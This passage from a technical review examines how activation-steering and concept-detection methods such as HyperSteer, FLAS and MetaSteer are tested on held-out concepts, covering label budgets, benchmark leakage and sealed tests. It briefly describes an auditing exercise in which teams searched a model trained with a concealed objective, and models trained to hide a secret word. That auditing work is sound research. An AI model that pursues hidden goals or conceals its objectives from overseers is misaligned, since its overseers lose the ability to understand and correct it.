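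Kantamneni and colleagues tested a shifted distribution when they translated the "living room" passages into French. *MAXBENCH* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) builds such a shift into its tests. It uses concepts with many members, such as animals or countries, and fits each method on only some of the members. For concepts with categories, half of the ten splits leave out a whole category, such as all mammals, and the other half leave out scattered individuals. The benchmark then steers the model and counts mentions of animals that were missing from the training data. On the smallest model, the version of difference-in-means that compares many pairs of classes produced about 72 such mentions, and ReFT-r1 produced about 6. Some of these mentions probably come from the language model's existing knowledge, since it can produce "zebra" once anything steers it towards animals. The main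 scores average over both types of split, so they don't show how much harder it is to recover a missing category than a few missing individuals.

In steering papers, a held-out concept is usually a new concept from the same list as the training concepts. Sun and colleagues train on up to about 16,000 descriptions and test on 500 others. *Beyond Steering Vector* (Jin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) does much the same for FLAS, a system that moves activations along a learned path determined by the description.

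Testing a method on a new family of concepts requires leaving the whole family out of training. Wu and colleagues found that the directions they fitted to 16,000 concepts cluster by subject, so a researcher could drop every concept in one cluster from training and test on those. This applies the missing-mammals design to whole concepts.

When an outsider chooses the concept, the designers can't have prepared for it, even by accident. The concept may still be easy, because it may be close to one the system was trained on. If the outsider asks for "references to bridges" and the training list has "mentions of bridges and tunnels", the system needs to generalise very little. A report should therefore state who chose the concept, when they chose it, and how close it is to the nearest training concept.

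### What has to be frozen

A frozen method can still respond to a new concept. What it can't do is change because somebody has seen how well it did on the test concepts. Six things have to be settled in advance:

- The training data, including whatever the researchers use to decide when to stop training. Wu and colleagues decided when to stop training their description-to-direction system from its results on 500 examples in the training portion, not on the test concepts.
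- The layer. Jin and colleagues tried FLAS at three layers of the smaller Gemma model and got held-out scores of 1.044, 0.946 and 1.015 at layers 10, 15 and 20. Anyone who chose a layer from those numbers would have used the test concepts to design the method.
- The settings, such as the size of a penalty or the number of dimensions. Appapogu and colleagues report each subspace method at whichever of five sizes scored best for the concept. Single-direction methods have only one size, so they get one try. The gap between the two groups on the smallest model (1.59 for the best subspace method against 1.04 for the best single direction) is too large for this to explain.
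- The selection rule, which determines how the method picks among candidates when a concept arrives. For SAEs, Appapogu and colleagues keep the latents whose activity correlates best with the concept labels. The rule can stay fixed while the chosen latents differ from concept to concept.
- The steering strength, or a rule for setting it. For most methods, Wu and colleagues multiply the factor they have chosen by the highest activation on the concept's detection test data. Nobody would have that data for a concept that has just arrived. Jin and colleagues use one strength for every concept, which is easier to freeze.
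- The prompts. In AxBench, GPT-4o-mini writes a steering prompt for each concept from a template, so the researchers have to fix the template. The same goes for the instructions to the judge.

A probe can also be tested on a held-out concept, although researchers can fix only its training recipe in advance. For example, they can choose the layer, penalty and cut-off rule using other concepts, then fit a bridge probe once on ten labelled bridge passages. That probe is a fair entry in a held-out test with a budget of ten labels.

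### Announcing the concept

Someone has to tell the method which concept to look for, and they can do so with a description, with examples or with both.

A method given only a description of a concept has a label budget of zero and has to connect words to something in the model's activations. Much of this depends on how well the system understands language. Sun and colleagues start their network from a copy of Gemma, which had already learned what a bridge is, so the new step is turning the phrase into a useful steering vector. Wu and colleagues gave their system the Chinese title of the *Tao Te Ching* as a description, and it returned a direction whose closest words included "ethical" and "moral", although they say the system works better in English.

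A vague description makes the test vague. One description in Wu and colleagues' paper covers business terms, entrepreneurship, finance and "formatting and coding indicators". A system could find a good direction for finance and still score poorly because the judge was checking for formatting.

When a held-out concept is specified by examples, the method has to infer what the positive passages share and the negative ones lack, and a few passages may not be enough to determine this. The learning curves from the earlier sections apply here too, but the researchers must also have frozen everything else beforehand.

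Giving the method both a description and examples is closest to what a user would do, since someone who can supply examples can usually also say what they are examples of. But then we can't tell from a good score which of the two the method used. The simplest remedy is to run the test three times, with the description alone, the examples alone and both together. Another check is to block the method's access to the description. When Jin and colleagues disabled the part of FLAS that reads the description, its held-out score fell from 1.015 to 0.109, so most of the score clearly depended on the description.

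A comparison also has to specify the concept in the same way for every method, because a description and ten examples provide different information.

### How novelty leaks away

AxBench's concepts are latent descriptions that Wu and colleagues collected in November 2024 from Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues latents. GPT-3.5-turbo or GPT-4o-mini wrote most of them. Because the list describes the SAEs under test, a concept without a latent is unlikely to appear on it, so the benchmark can't reveal gaps in the dictionary, such as a missing latent for "passages that hint a bridge is unsafe". The list also has the biases of its writers. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of these labels limits the quality of their concepts.

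The problem is somewhat different for a system such as FLAS, which doesn't use the SAE. Jin and colleagues also trained a version for Qwen, another company's model, using the same Gemma-derived concepts, and it scored 0.960 on held-out ones. FLAS can therefore succeed on concepts from outside the steered model's own dictionary. However, the training and test descriptions come from the same list, written in the same style by the same sort of process.

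Random splits leave near-duplicate concepts in both the training and test sets. In the AxBench list, Wu and colleagues point to a cluster of code-error concepts that includes "error messages related to system calls and file operations", "references to errors and warnings, especially related to file or access issues" and at least three similar entries. Suppose a researcher moves 500 of 16,000 concepts to the test set at random. If a test concept has one close relative, the relative stays in training about 97 per cent of the time. If it has four, the chance that all four also go to the test set is about one in a million. A system tested on one of the code-error concepts has therefore almost certainly trained on another.

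Improvement with scale is also hard to interpret. FLAS's held-out scores rise with the number of training concepts, which may mean that the system has learned a more general skill, or that a longer list contains closer matches to the test concepts. A simple baseline would help distinguish these explanations. For each held-out description, it would find the most similar training description and use that concept's direction unchanged. If this lookup scores nearly as well as the trained system, the test concepts were hardly new.

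In video recognition, *A New Split for Evaluating True Zero-Shot Action Recognition* (2021) proposes removing test classes that resemble the pretraining classes in either meaning or appearance. Comparing names alone is not enough, since "typing" in one dataset matches "using computer" in another mainly because the videos look alike. The equivalent for language models would be to compare both the descriptions and the fitted directions, and drop any test concept that is close to a training concept on either measure.

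A public list of held-out concepts also becomes a weaker test over time, because each research team sees the scores of earlier methods on it and tunes its own method until it does better. Jin and colleagues report that AxBench's list of held-out concepts was never released, so they made their own by setting aside 500 concepts at random before training, and scored 100 of them. (Wu and colleagues did publish the 500 concepts they excluded from their own system's training, so the missing list may be the separate held-out set that Sun and colleagues used.) As a result, Jin and colleagues compare FLAS's held-out scores with scores from a different set of concepts.

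Using a different sample of held-out concepts probably matters little. Jin and colleagues scored FLAS on all 500 of their held-out concepts, and the average scores for five separate groups of 100 were between 0.994 and 1.023. But these groups are all random samples from one list, so their agreement doesn't show how FLAS would do on concepts from elsewhere.

Repeated use of the 100 concepts is a more serious worry. Jin and colleagues used them for the main result and for 14 altered versions of the system, with different layers, numbers of steps and training methods. Their paired statistics imply that the measured difference between two versions is typically off by about 0.02. If ten versions were equally good and someone kept the top scorer, it would look about 0.02 better than it is. FLAS's lead over prompting on the larger Gemma model is about the same size (1.113 against 1.091), although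 the noise estimate comes from the smaller model. Jin and colleagues don't appear to have kept the top scorer, since the version that steers at layer 10 did better than the one in their main result.

The identities of the held-out concepts are now public, so other researchers can compare methods on exactly the same test, but they can also tune their methods on it.

Information can also leak through the judge. In these steering benchmarks, GPT-4o-mini writes the responses that the systems learn to imitate and then grades the systems' output. A system that has learned GPT-4o-mini's style may therefore have an advantage on every new concept. Sun and colleagues found that their system steered better when trained on GPT-4o-mini's responses than on Gemma's own. They suspect that either Gemma's responses were worse or the judge favours text like its own. Using a different judge, or a sample of human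 ratings, would help to tell which.

### Two precedents from image recognition

Zero-shot image recognition has the same structure as steering from a description. A system trains on images of some classes and then has to recognise others from information such as a list of attributes. Xian, Schiele and Akata (2017), in *Zero-Shot Learning*, pointed out that some published results were flawed because the networks used had been pretrained on test classes. Researchers typically took image features from a network already trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, without making sure that the test classes weren't among them.

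An extended version, also called *Zero-Shot Learning* (2017), counts the test classes that were also in ImageNet. On AWA1, a set of animal photographs, 6 of the 10 test classes were, including the leopard and the giant panda. The count was 7 of 12 on aPY, another standard set, and 6 of 72 on SUN, a set of scenes, including "bridge". All the methods were more accurate on the overlapping classes than on the rest. The paper proposes new splits without the overlap, and *A Generative Model For Zero Shot Learning Using Conditional Variational Autoencoders* (2017) confirms that accuracy drops on them.

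Nobody can remove the overlap in this way for language models, because any concept that a person can describe in a sentence is likely to be in their training text. The image networks had a more direct advantage, because they had trained on photographs labelled with the test classes. The closest equivalent in interpretability is a system whose concept-specific training included the test concept or a near-duplicate, and researchers can check for that. General knowledge from pretraining is less of a problem as long as the baselines have it too. For example, prompting Gemma to mention bridges draws on the same knowledge as a network copied from Gemma.

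Xian and colleagues also argued for a more realistic test, generalised zero-shot learning, which includes both familiar and new classes. This exposes a system that assigns everything to the classes it was trained on. In a steering benchmark, the equivalent check is whether a system asked for bridges steers towards a neighbouring training concept, such as tunnels. A concept score that only measures bridges would mark this as a failure without showing the cause.

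The other precedent is few-shot learning, where a model must learn each new class from a handful of labelled images. Meta-learning methods prepare a model for this by training it on many small tasks. *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification* (2019) compares these methods, under the same conditions, with a simple baseline that trains an ordinary classifier on the familiar classes and then fits a new final layer to the few examples of each new class. With a deeper network, the baseline was competitive with recent meta-learning methods on two standard datasets. When the new classes came from a different domain than the familiar ones, it compared favourably with all the meta-learning methods tested.

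Dhillon, Chaudhari and colleagues (2019), in *A Baseline for Few-Shot Image Classification*, went further with fine-tuning, which adjusts the whole network on the few examples. When they also let it use the unlabelled test images, it beat the best published methods on four datasets. They used the same settings for every dataset, so the result doesn't depend on tuning to each one.

In the tables of their steering papers, Sun et al. and Jin et al. leave the held-out column blank for difference-in-means, ReFT-r1 and the fine-tuning methods, since these can't steer from a description alone. Prompting is the only baseline from AxBench with a held-out score. But a researcher could still give ReFT-r1 six or twelve examples of each held-out concept, with all its settings fixed beforehand. Going by the image precedent, that is the comparison in which a complicated method is most likely to do badly,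 particularly if the new concepts belong to a new family. Until somebody runs it, a held-out score shows that a system can work without labels for the test concept, but not that it does better than a simple method with a few labels.

Dhillon and colleagues also proposed a measure of how hard each few-shot task is, so that results on easy and hard tasks aren't mixed together. A similar measure for held-out concepts might be the distance to the nearest training concept. Plotting the steering score against this distance would show whether the score falls as concepts become less familiar.

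### Sealed tests

A sealed test keeps something secret until the entrants have committed themselves. How much the result shows depends on what was secret.

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), is the best-known sealed test in interpretability. It has two tracks. In one, entrants identify a circuit, the set of components and connections that a model uses for a task. In the other, they find where the model represents a variable, such as the country a city belongs to, and how to read it from the activations. The tasks include arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which the model should complete with "Mary".

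*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition with four teams and ten methods. For each task, entrants got training data, validation data and a public test set, while the organisers kept a private test set. Entrants uploaded the finished product for the organisers to score. For circuits, each team uploaded either nine circuits of different sizes or a single file of importance scores for every combination of model and task that it entered.

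The uploaded circuit or feature map was frozen, and the organisers had fixed the tasks, the models, the metrics and the altered inputs used to intervene on the model. However, the teams knew the tasks and could change almost all of their own decisions until the upload. They could choose the layer, method and settings separately for arithmetic and for multiple-choice questions, guided by the validation data and the public test set. The individual test questions were secret. In most tasks these are new examples of a familiar kind, and in the Mary-and-John task they also use names and objects absent from the public data, a mild shift from that data.

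The private set therefore protects against overfitting to particular questions, but less well for some tasks than others, since it has 1,000 sentences for the Mary-and-John task and only 50 for the simple multiple-choice task. It doesn't test whether a method works on a concept that its designers didn't expect. Mueller and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They warn that studying the same tasks can lead to "hill-climbing on narrow distributions", and they included two tasks that interpretability researchers had rarely or never studied. In the track on variables, they found that a supervised method did best and that SAE latents did no better than the raw dimensions of the activations. Training sets in that track ranged from 110 to 100,000 examples, so the supervised method's advantage may depend on the number of labels.

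In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues describe an exercise in which teams searched a model for an objective that its trainers had concealed. Any description or labelled example would have revealed the objective, so the teams had to discover what the concept was, which is harder than detecting one that somebody has named. In the terms of the table above, both the concept and the person choosing it were new.

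In a search for a hidden objective, the target is fixed, but investigators can change their method as they go. If one tool gets them nowhere, they can try another, and what they learn early on affects what they do next. A real audit would work the same way, so the exercise is a good test of a team with a set of tools. It is a weaker test of any one tool, because a team might succeed through clever questioning without using an SAE, or might find the first hint with an SAE and everything else by other means. A single hidden objective also provides only one concept to test, however many teams look for it.

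A test of one method could borrow from both designs. The method's designers would deposit the finished system, including its code, weights, prompts and rule for setting the strength. Someone who hadn't seen the training list would then write about 100 concepts from several families, each with a description and some labelled passages. The organisers would run the system and the baselines once, publish the list with the scores, and write a new list for the next round. Generating texts would take little work compared with choosing the concepts and checking the labels.

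## How methods perform on concepts they were not trained on

If a held-out test supplies only the name of a concept, such as "mentions of a bridge", per-concept learners such as difference-in-means, probes and ReFT-r1 cannot be tested because they have no labels to fit. An SAE could still be tested by choosing the latent whose description fits the concept best, but none of the concepts on the AxBench list are held out for an SAE.

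A hypernetwork avoids the problem. It is a neural network whose output is the parameters or vectors that another network uses. A per-concept learner $A$ computes

$$w_c = A(\text{labelled examples of } c),$$

while a hypernetwork $H$ computes

$$w_c = H_\theta(\text{description of } c).$$

Researchers fit the weights $\theta$ on labelled examples of many concepts. The network then produces a vector for a new concept in one run.

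### From a description to a steering vector

HyperSteer uses a hypernetwork for steering. Sun and colleagues built three versions, which differ in what the network can read:

- The first version reads only the description, so it produces the same vector for every prompt, as difference-in-means does.
- The "in-context" version reads the description together with the user's prompt.
- The "cross-attention" version reads the description and, at each of its layers, the activations that the steered model computes for the prompt. The vector for bridges can then differ between a request for a pasta recipe and a question about tax.

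The hypernetwork starts as a copy of the Gemma model it steers, without the last few layers. Sun and colleagues add the vector it produces to Gemma's activations at layer 20, then train the hypernetwork to make the steered Gemma more likely to write a response that GPT-4o-mini wrote to include the concept. Gemma itself stays unchanged. Each concept has 72 such responses, so the full list of about 16,000 concepts provides more than a million.

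The table gives the steering scores for 500 concepts from the training list (held-in) and 500 others (held-out).

| Method | Gemma-2-2B, held-in | Gemma-2-2B, held-out | Gemma-2-9B, held-in | Gemma-2-9B, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 0.762 | 1.075 | 1.091 |
| ReFT-r1, fitted to each concept | 0.509 | – | 0.630 | – |
| LoReFT, fitted to each concept | 0.722 | – | 0.777 | – |
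| HyperSteer, description only | 0.512 | 0.373 | 0.751 | 0.633 |
| HyperSteer, in-context | 0.547 | 0.480 | 0.842 | 0.760 |
| HyperSteer, cross-attention | 0.742 | 0.608 | 1.091 | 0.934 |

The abstract describes HyperSteer as "on par" with prompting. That is true on the held-in concepts, but on the held-out ones its best version scores 20 per cent lower than prompting on the smaller model and 14 per cent lower on the larger one. Prompting involves no training on either set, so its scores indicate how hard each set is. It scores slightly higher on the held-out set, so harder concepts do not explain HyperSteer's lower scores there.

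Sun and colleagues emphasise that the cross-attention version does better on concepts it never saw (0.608) than ReFT-r1 does on concepts it was fitted to (0.509). But the methods differ in more than their training, because ReFT-r1 learns one direction per concept while the cross-attention version computes a new vector for each prompt. The description-only version is closer to ReFT-r1, and on the smaller model it scores almost the same on held-in concepts (0.512 against 0.509). On held-out concepts it falls to 0.373, so labels for the concept still add about 0.14. On the larger model it scores 0.633 on held-out concepts, the same as ReFT-r1 with labels.

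Most of the cross-attention version's advantage comes from adapting to the prompt. On the smaller model, this adds 0.230 on held-in concepts and 0.235 on held-out ones. Because these gains are nearly equal, they provide little evidence about how well the system generalises across concepts.

### Learning curves over the number of concepts

Sun and colleagues also trained each version on sets of 10 to about 16,000 concepts, with 72 responses per concept, and plotted the held-out score against the number of training concepts. The horizontal axis of the learning curves in earlier sections was the number of labels for the tested concept, which is always zero here.

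On a logarithmic axis, the curves are roughly straight. If $C$ is the number of training concepts, then

$$\text{score}(C) \approx a + b \log_2 C,$$

so every doubling of the list adds about the same amount, $b$. Going from 10 to 16,000 concepts takes 10.6 doublings. A score can't be below zero, so the best version gained at most 0.608/10.6, or 0.057, per doubling on average. At that rate, reaching prompting's 0.762 would take at least another 2.7 doublings, or more than 100,000 concepts, assuming that the line stays straight.

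Sharing one network also saves computing. Sun and colleagues estimate that fitting one ReFT-r1 vector takes about 666 trillion arithmetic operations. They then measured how many operations per concept it took to train HyperSteer to the same loss on ten held-in concepts. This number falls as the list of concepts grows, and their fitted formula levels off at about 88 trillion. By that formula, HyperSteer starts to need less computing than ReFT-r1 at about 280 concepts.

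Jin and colleagues plotted the same kind of curve for FLAS, with one run each at 9, 500, 1,862, 5,458 and about 16,000 training concepts. The held-out score rises throughout and passes the prompting score somewhere between 1,862 and 5,458 concepts. The standard deviation of the scores across held-out concepts is 0.36 with 500 training concepts and 0.39 with 1,862, but 0.24 with the full list, so a system trained on a medium-sized list steers some new concepts well and others badly. This fits the suspicion that steering a new concept well depends on having a similar concept in the training list, although a general skill that develops gradually could produce a similar pattern.

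### Steering in several steps

FLAS differs from HyperSteer mainly in how it changes the activations. Ordinary steering adds one vector to every token. FLAS trains a small network, about the size of one layer of Gemma, to output a velocity $v$, which is the direction and speed at which an activation should move. It then moves the activation in $N$ steps:

$$h_{k+1} = h_k + \frac{T}{N}\, v\!\left(h_k, \frac{kT}{N}, c\right).$$

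Here $h_0$ is the original activation, $c$ is the description of the concept, and $T$ sets the strength. With the usual settings of $T = 2$ and $N = 3$, each step adds two-thirds of the current velocity. The network recomputes the velocity separately for each token after every step, so the path can bend. If the velocity were constant, the formula would reduce to $h + Tv$, which is ordinary steering with strength $T$.

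The description passes through the first two layers of Gemma, which stay frozen, and the output goes to the velocity network. Jin and colleagues drew a random $T$ between 0.5 and 2 at each training step so that the system would work at different strengths. They used $T = 2$ for every concept in the test.

On the smaller Gemma model, FLAS scored 1.025 on held-in concepts, 1.015 on the main sample of 100 held-out concepts and 1.003 on all 500. It therefore scored almost as well on new concepts, whereas HyperSteer's score fell by 0.134. One possible reason is that FLAS has less room to memorise individual concepts, with about 98 million trainable parameters compared with about 2.6 billion for HyperSteer. Jin and colleagues didn't test this, and on the larger model FLAS's score did fall somewhat, from 1.185 on held-in concepts to 1.113 on held-out ones.

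Jin and colleagues took their prompting scores from Sun and colleagues, who used the same steered models, judge and averaging method. On the smaller model, FLAS's lead over prompting is about 0.24, far more than the differences between samples of concepts. On the larger model, the lead is too small to distinguish from noise.

Part of the gain comes from the repeated steps. The score is 0.837 with one step and 0.970 with two, and it doesn't improve significantly beyond three. Even the one-step version beats HyperSteer, perhaps because it can treat each token differently, though the two systems also differ in other ways.

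The steering score does not penalise false statements, as one of the printed examples shows. The concept was "numerical references or identifiers", and the instruction asked why people can see the stars in the countryside but not in the city. FLAS's answer scored 1.2, though it was full of invented figures, including 75 stars for rural areas and 1,200 dollars of environmental damage. The prompted model explained light pollution without using numbers and scored 0.

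### One set of adapters for every concept

In *MetaSteer*, Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026) add small trainable matrices, called low-rank adapters, to the parts of each layer that control attention, the mechanism by which a token draws on information from other tokens. They train the adapters once per model on pairs of responses to the same instruction, one preferred and one not, taken from AxBench's concept lists. The training method, direct preference optimisation, makes the preferred response more likely relative to the other.

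MetaSteer uses the same adapters for every concept, so only the model's input specifies the concept. This makes it resemble fine-tuning a model to follow prompts such as "include something about bridges". Of the three systems, MetaSteer is the least like a steering vector, and its advantage over prompting may come largely from the extra training.

The table below shows the scores from Jafari and colleagues next to those from the other two papers. The prompting score in each row is the one that row's paper used for comparison.

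| System | Gemma-2-2B | Prompting, same model | Gemma-2-9B | Prompting, same model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyperSteer, cross-attention | 0.608 | 0.762 | 0.934 | 1.091 |
| FLAS | 1.015 | 0.762 | 1.113 | 1.091 |
| MetaSteer | 1.51 | 1.05 | 1.52 | 1.24 |

The last row of the table uses a different scale from the others, so it doesn't show that MetaSteer is far ahead. The same baseline, prompting the smaller Gemma model, scores 0.762 in one paper and 1.05 in another. Part of the difference comes from the order of averaging. AxBench, HyperSteer and FLAS take the harmonic mean of the three ratings for each response and then average the results. MetaSteer appears to average each rating first and then take the harmonic mean. This calculation matches its aggregate score, to within rounding, in all twelve rows of its AxBench results.

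Averaging the ratings across responses before taking their harmonic mean always gives a score at least as high as averaging each response's harmonic mean, and the difference is largest when many responses lack the concept completely. For example, if one response gets ratings of 0, 2 and 2 and another gets 2, 2 and 2, their steering scores are 0 and 2, which average to 1. Averaging the ratings first gives 1, 2 and 2, and their harmonic mean is 1.5. MetaSteer's 1.51 and FLAS's 1.015 are on these different scales, so they can't be compared. Jafari and colleagues also mix the two scales when they say that HyperSteer's published score is below their own prompting reference, though HyperSteer does fall short of prompting on held-out concepts in its own paper.

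Jafari and colleagues ran prompting themselves and scored it the same way as MetaSteer, so the comparison within the MetaSteer paper is sound on this point. MetaSteer beats prompting on all six models they tested, by 0.06 to 0.65. On the smaller Gemma model, MetaSteer has a higher average concept rating than prompting (1.42 versus 0.74) and higher fluency (1.67 versus 1.06), but a lower rating for following the instruction (1.47 versus 1.77). They kept the test concepts out of training but used the same instructions for training and testing, so some of the gain may come from practice on those instructions.

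MetaSteer is also the only one of the three whose designers tested it on targets outside the AxBench list. On a benchmark for steering models to answer in a given language, it beat the best published method on all six models, by 0.7 to 9.9 points out of 100. On a benchmark of personality traits, both methods scored at least 4.92 out of 5, too close to the maximum to show much difference.

A third test measured whether steering models towards emotions such as anger changed their behaviour in two bargaining games in the same direction as those emotions change people's. MetaSteer scored 15 to 22 out of 30, and the reference method scored 11 to 18. A method that shifted behaviour at random would average about 15, so these scores are weak evidence that the steering works as intended.

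### Side effects and other languages

Steering may also damage abilities that the three ratings don't cover. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods, including prompting, HyperSteer and FLAS, on the two Gemma models. They used eleven measures of side effects, including general knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and refusal of harmful requests. They expressed each change as a share of the measure's range and averaged the eleven shares.

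Every activation-editing method that got more of the concept into the text than prompting also caused larger side effects on average. For example, A-PSR, which learns a direction and adjusts its strength for each token, raised the concept rating by 1.30 on the larger model, but its side effects averaged 12 per cent of the range.

Weighting eleven measures equally is debatable, so Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a million random weightings. When every weighting was equally likely, in more than 99.8 per cent of cases no other method beat prompting on both counts. When most of the weight fell on a few measures, this was true in 89 per cent of cases for the smaller model and 92 per cent for the larger one.

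The suite trains and tests on the same 500 concepts, so it doesn't measure how methods perform on held-out concepts, but it does test them on prompts translated into Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. Retention is the gain in steering score in those four languages divided by the gain in English. On the smaller model, it was 1.00 for prompting, 0.57 for HyperSteer and 0.43 for FLAS, the lowest of the 13 methods with a large enough gain to measure. FLAS raised the concept rating by 1.06 in English and 0.47 in the other languages. A network that reads activations has probably learned patterns from English text, while prompting relies on a model that can already follow instructions in several languages.

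These versions of HyperSteer and FLAS are weaker than the originals. Yang and colleagues trained both on 500 concepts instead of 16,000, and their HyperSteer network had four layers, compared with 22 in the original for the smaller model. In Jin and colleagues' own results, FLAS is still behind prompting when trained on 500 concepts. Training on all 16,000 might also make FLAS transfer better to other languages, but nobody has reported that test.

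Yang and colleagues also varied the number of labelled examples per concept, from 6 to 144. HyperSteer kept a relatively large part of its full effect with only a few. Its network learns from examples pooled across concepts, so six for each of 500 concepts still give it 3,000 texts. Pooling alone may not explain the result, though, because FLAS pools its data in the same way and needed many more examples to come close to its full effect. Each method is also measured against its own best result, so difference-in-means looks efficient too, although its full effect is small.

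### Detecting a concept from its description

Held-out tests have mostly focused on steering, but a detector can also work from a description of a concept. *Retrieval is Enough* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2026) compares two ways of doing this with an SAE.

An activation oracle is a language model fine-tuned to answer questions about activations. Researchers insert an activation into the oracle and ask, for example, "Does this text involve bridges?" The detection score is how strongly the oracle favours "Yes" over "No". Oracles learn from tasks such as classifying sentiment or topic and predicting the text that produced an activation, but users can ask about any concept they can put into words. Balasubramanian and Feizi used an oracle that other researchers had released for the larger Gemma model.

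The paper's own method, HARP, is an agent, meaning a language model (here GPT-4o-mini) that can call tools and act on the results. Its tools include a search over 26 million stored activations with the text around each one. To detect a named concept, the agent writes 25 minimal-pair sentences, which differ as little as possible apart from the concept. A pair for bridges might be "We crossed the old bridge" and "We crossed the old square". The agent runs the sentences through Gemma, computes a difference-in-means direction from the activations, and scores each test passage by its highest-scoring token.

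The methods were tested on ten AxBench concepts. AUROC was measured twice, once with all the negatives and once with only the hard ones, which are on a related topic but don't contain the concept.

| Method | All negatives | Hard negatives only |
|---|---|---|
| Agent (HARP) | 0.892 | 0.856 |
| Activation oracle | 0.877 | 0.756 |
| SAE latent taken by its description | 0.704 | 0.693 |

The SAE's 0.704 is close to the 0.695 that Wu and colleagues found for the same way of choosing latents. The difference between the agent and the oracle is less certain. Of the 768 test texts, 720 are positives or random negatives, so the 0.10 lead on hard negatives depends on 48 texts. The two methods also combined tokens differently. The agent took the highest score, while the oracle received the passage's average activation, which can hide a concept that appears in only a few words. Kantamneni and colleagues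 found that this kind of difference can by itself make one method outperform another.

The detection recipe doesn't use the stored texts, despite the title's emphasis on retrieval. It is difference-in-means on sentences that the agent writes, with 25 generated labels, so its label budget is 25 even though no person wrote or labeled anything. AxBench's version of difference-in-means scored 0.942 with 144 generated labels, on other concepts and layers, so the agent's result is about what one would expect from a simple method with fewer examples. An obvious baseline would be to ask GPT-4o-mini whether the concept is present in the passage.

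Balasubramanian and Feizi also tried tasks in which nobody names the concept. In one, they used 20 versions of Gemma that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The methods had to guess the word, or a related one, from the activations. The oracle succeeded 80 per cent of the time, the agent 73 per cent and the SAE 51 per cent. For this task the agent did rely on retrieval, making a single search for similar activations and taking the dominant theme of the texts it returned.

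In another task, the methods had to list the main topics of a passage. The agent did poorly on summaries of American legislation until Balasubramanian and Feizi added some legal documents to its database. They present this as an advantage over SAEs, which would need retraining. But they changed the method after seeing it do poorly on the test material, so the later result on legislation isn't a held-out score.

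### Where the generality comes from

HyperSteer and FLAS get most of their ability to handle new concepts from supervised training on other concepts. When FLAS is trained on nine concepts, most of its responses score close to zero, even though its encoder already contains Gemma's first layers. An encoder that represents the meaning of a description is therefore not enough, and the network also needs training on thousands of examples of how a described concept should change the activations.

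A smaller experiment by Sun and colleagues gives similar evidence. They started one hypernetwork from Gemma's weights and another from random weights, and trained each for one pass through the data. On held-out concepts, the first scored 0.623 and the second 0.582. The test used only ten concepts, so the difference is well within the noise. The second network did nearly as well even though it had to learn what the descriptions meant almost entirely from the steering examples.

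Prompting and the agent depend instead on what a language model has already learned. Prompting works because the model's developers trained it to follow all kinds of instructions, so its generality also comes from supervised training, done earlier and for another purpose. The agent depends on GPT-4o-mini's ability to write sentences about a bridge on request.

The agent also shows how a method that learns each concept separately can be tested on held-out concepts. Someone with only a description of a concept can ask a language model for labelled examples, as Wu and colleagues did for AxBench, and fit difference-in-means, ReFT-r1 or any other such method to them. Because ReFT-r1 and LoReFT learn each concept from scratch, their held-in scores are a reasonable, though slightly high, estimate of how well this approach would work on a new concept.

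In this comparison, HyperSteer's advantage depends on the model. On the smaller Gemma model, its held-out score of 0.608 is higher than ReFT-r1's 0.509 but lower than LoReFT's 0.722. On the larger one, its score of 0.934 is higher than both ReFT-r1's 0.630 and LoReFT's 0.777. FLAS scores higher than all three on each model, with 1.015 on the smaller and 1.113 on the larger. Since generated labels are so cheap, FLAS's higher scores are a better reason to train one system across many concepts than the savings on labels, at least for new concepts that resemble the ones it was trained on.

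## Whether a win can be credited to interpretability

Suppose a method needs fewer labels than its rivals and keeps its lead on concepts that it never saw in training. To conclude that it won because it revealed something about the model, a researcher needs four premises:

1. The method beats the best supervised learner that has the same label budget.
2. No label went uncounted.
3. The advantage lasts on concepts that the designers did not know when they froze the method.
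4. The advantage comes from having found the model's own concepts, and not from unlabelled data, the model's pretraining or the concept's description.

A label-budget test bears on premises 1 and 2, and a held-out test bears on premise 3. Neither bears on premise 4.

### Baselines, labels and new concepts

Premise 1 is a claim about every supervised learner, including untried ones. Researchers can support it only by making their baselines hard to beat, and Kantamneni and colleagues recommend putting as much effort into optimising the baselines as into the new method. A defender of SAEs can fairly reply that this demand never ends, since a critic can answer every win by proposing another baseline. One way out is to agree on the baselines and their tuning before anyone sees results, and to claim a win only over those baselines.

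Premise 2 is awkward to apply to systems that train on many concepts. FLAS has a label budget of zero for a new concept, but it learned from labelled responses for about 16,000 others. Someone defending an SAE can object that comparing the two is unfair, because the SAE trained without concept labels. A report can address this by stating how many labels each method used for the tested concept and how many it used for all other concepts.

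No concept list goes into training an SAE, so the second number looks like zero and premise 3 looks easy to satisfy. But researchers choose SAE designs by their benchmark scores, so a design can end up fitted to the benchmark. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) tested a new design on the original probing test from *SAEBench*, a standard suite of tests for SAEs. That test uses five datasets, and the design beat the available alternatives at both layers and both sparsity levels. On the 113 datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues, it improved on them only marginally. The wider set may contain more concepts that no SAE handles well, such as whether a headline ran on the front page. In that case the advantage is limited to certain kinds of concept, and the claim should specify which.

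Some of these gains may also be due to luck. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained four variants of one SAE design with three random seeds each. On SAEBench's probing test with a single latent, each seed gave a different best variant. A developer who trains every variant once and keeps the winner may have picked it by chance, which a test on a sealed list of concepts would probably reveal.

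### Two winners that explain nothing

Suppose a company collects 50 million labelled passages covering 100,000 concepts and trains one large network on them. The network takes a language model's activations and up to 64 labelled passages for a new concept, and returns a detector. On a sealed list of concepts, its detectors beat every probe and SAE at every label budget. Premises 1 to 3 hold, but nobody can explain how the network arrives at its detectors.

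The network could only succeed if the language model represents concepts in a regular way, so the win is itself a modest discovery. It shows that some rule connects concepts to activations and carries over from one concept to the next, but it doesn't show what the rule is.

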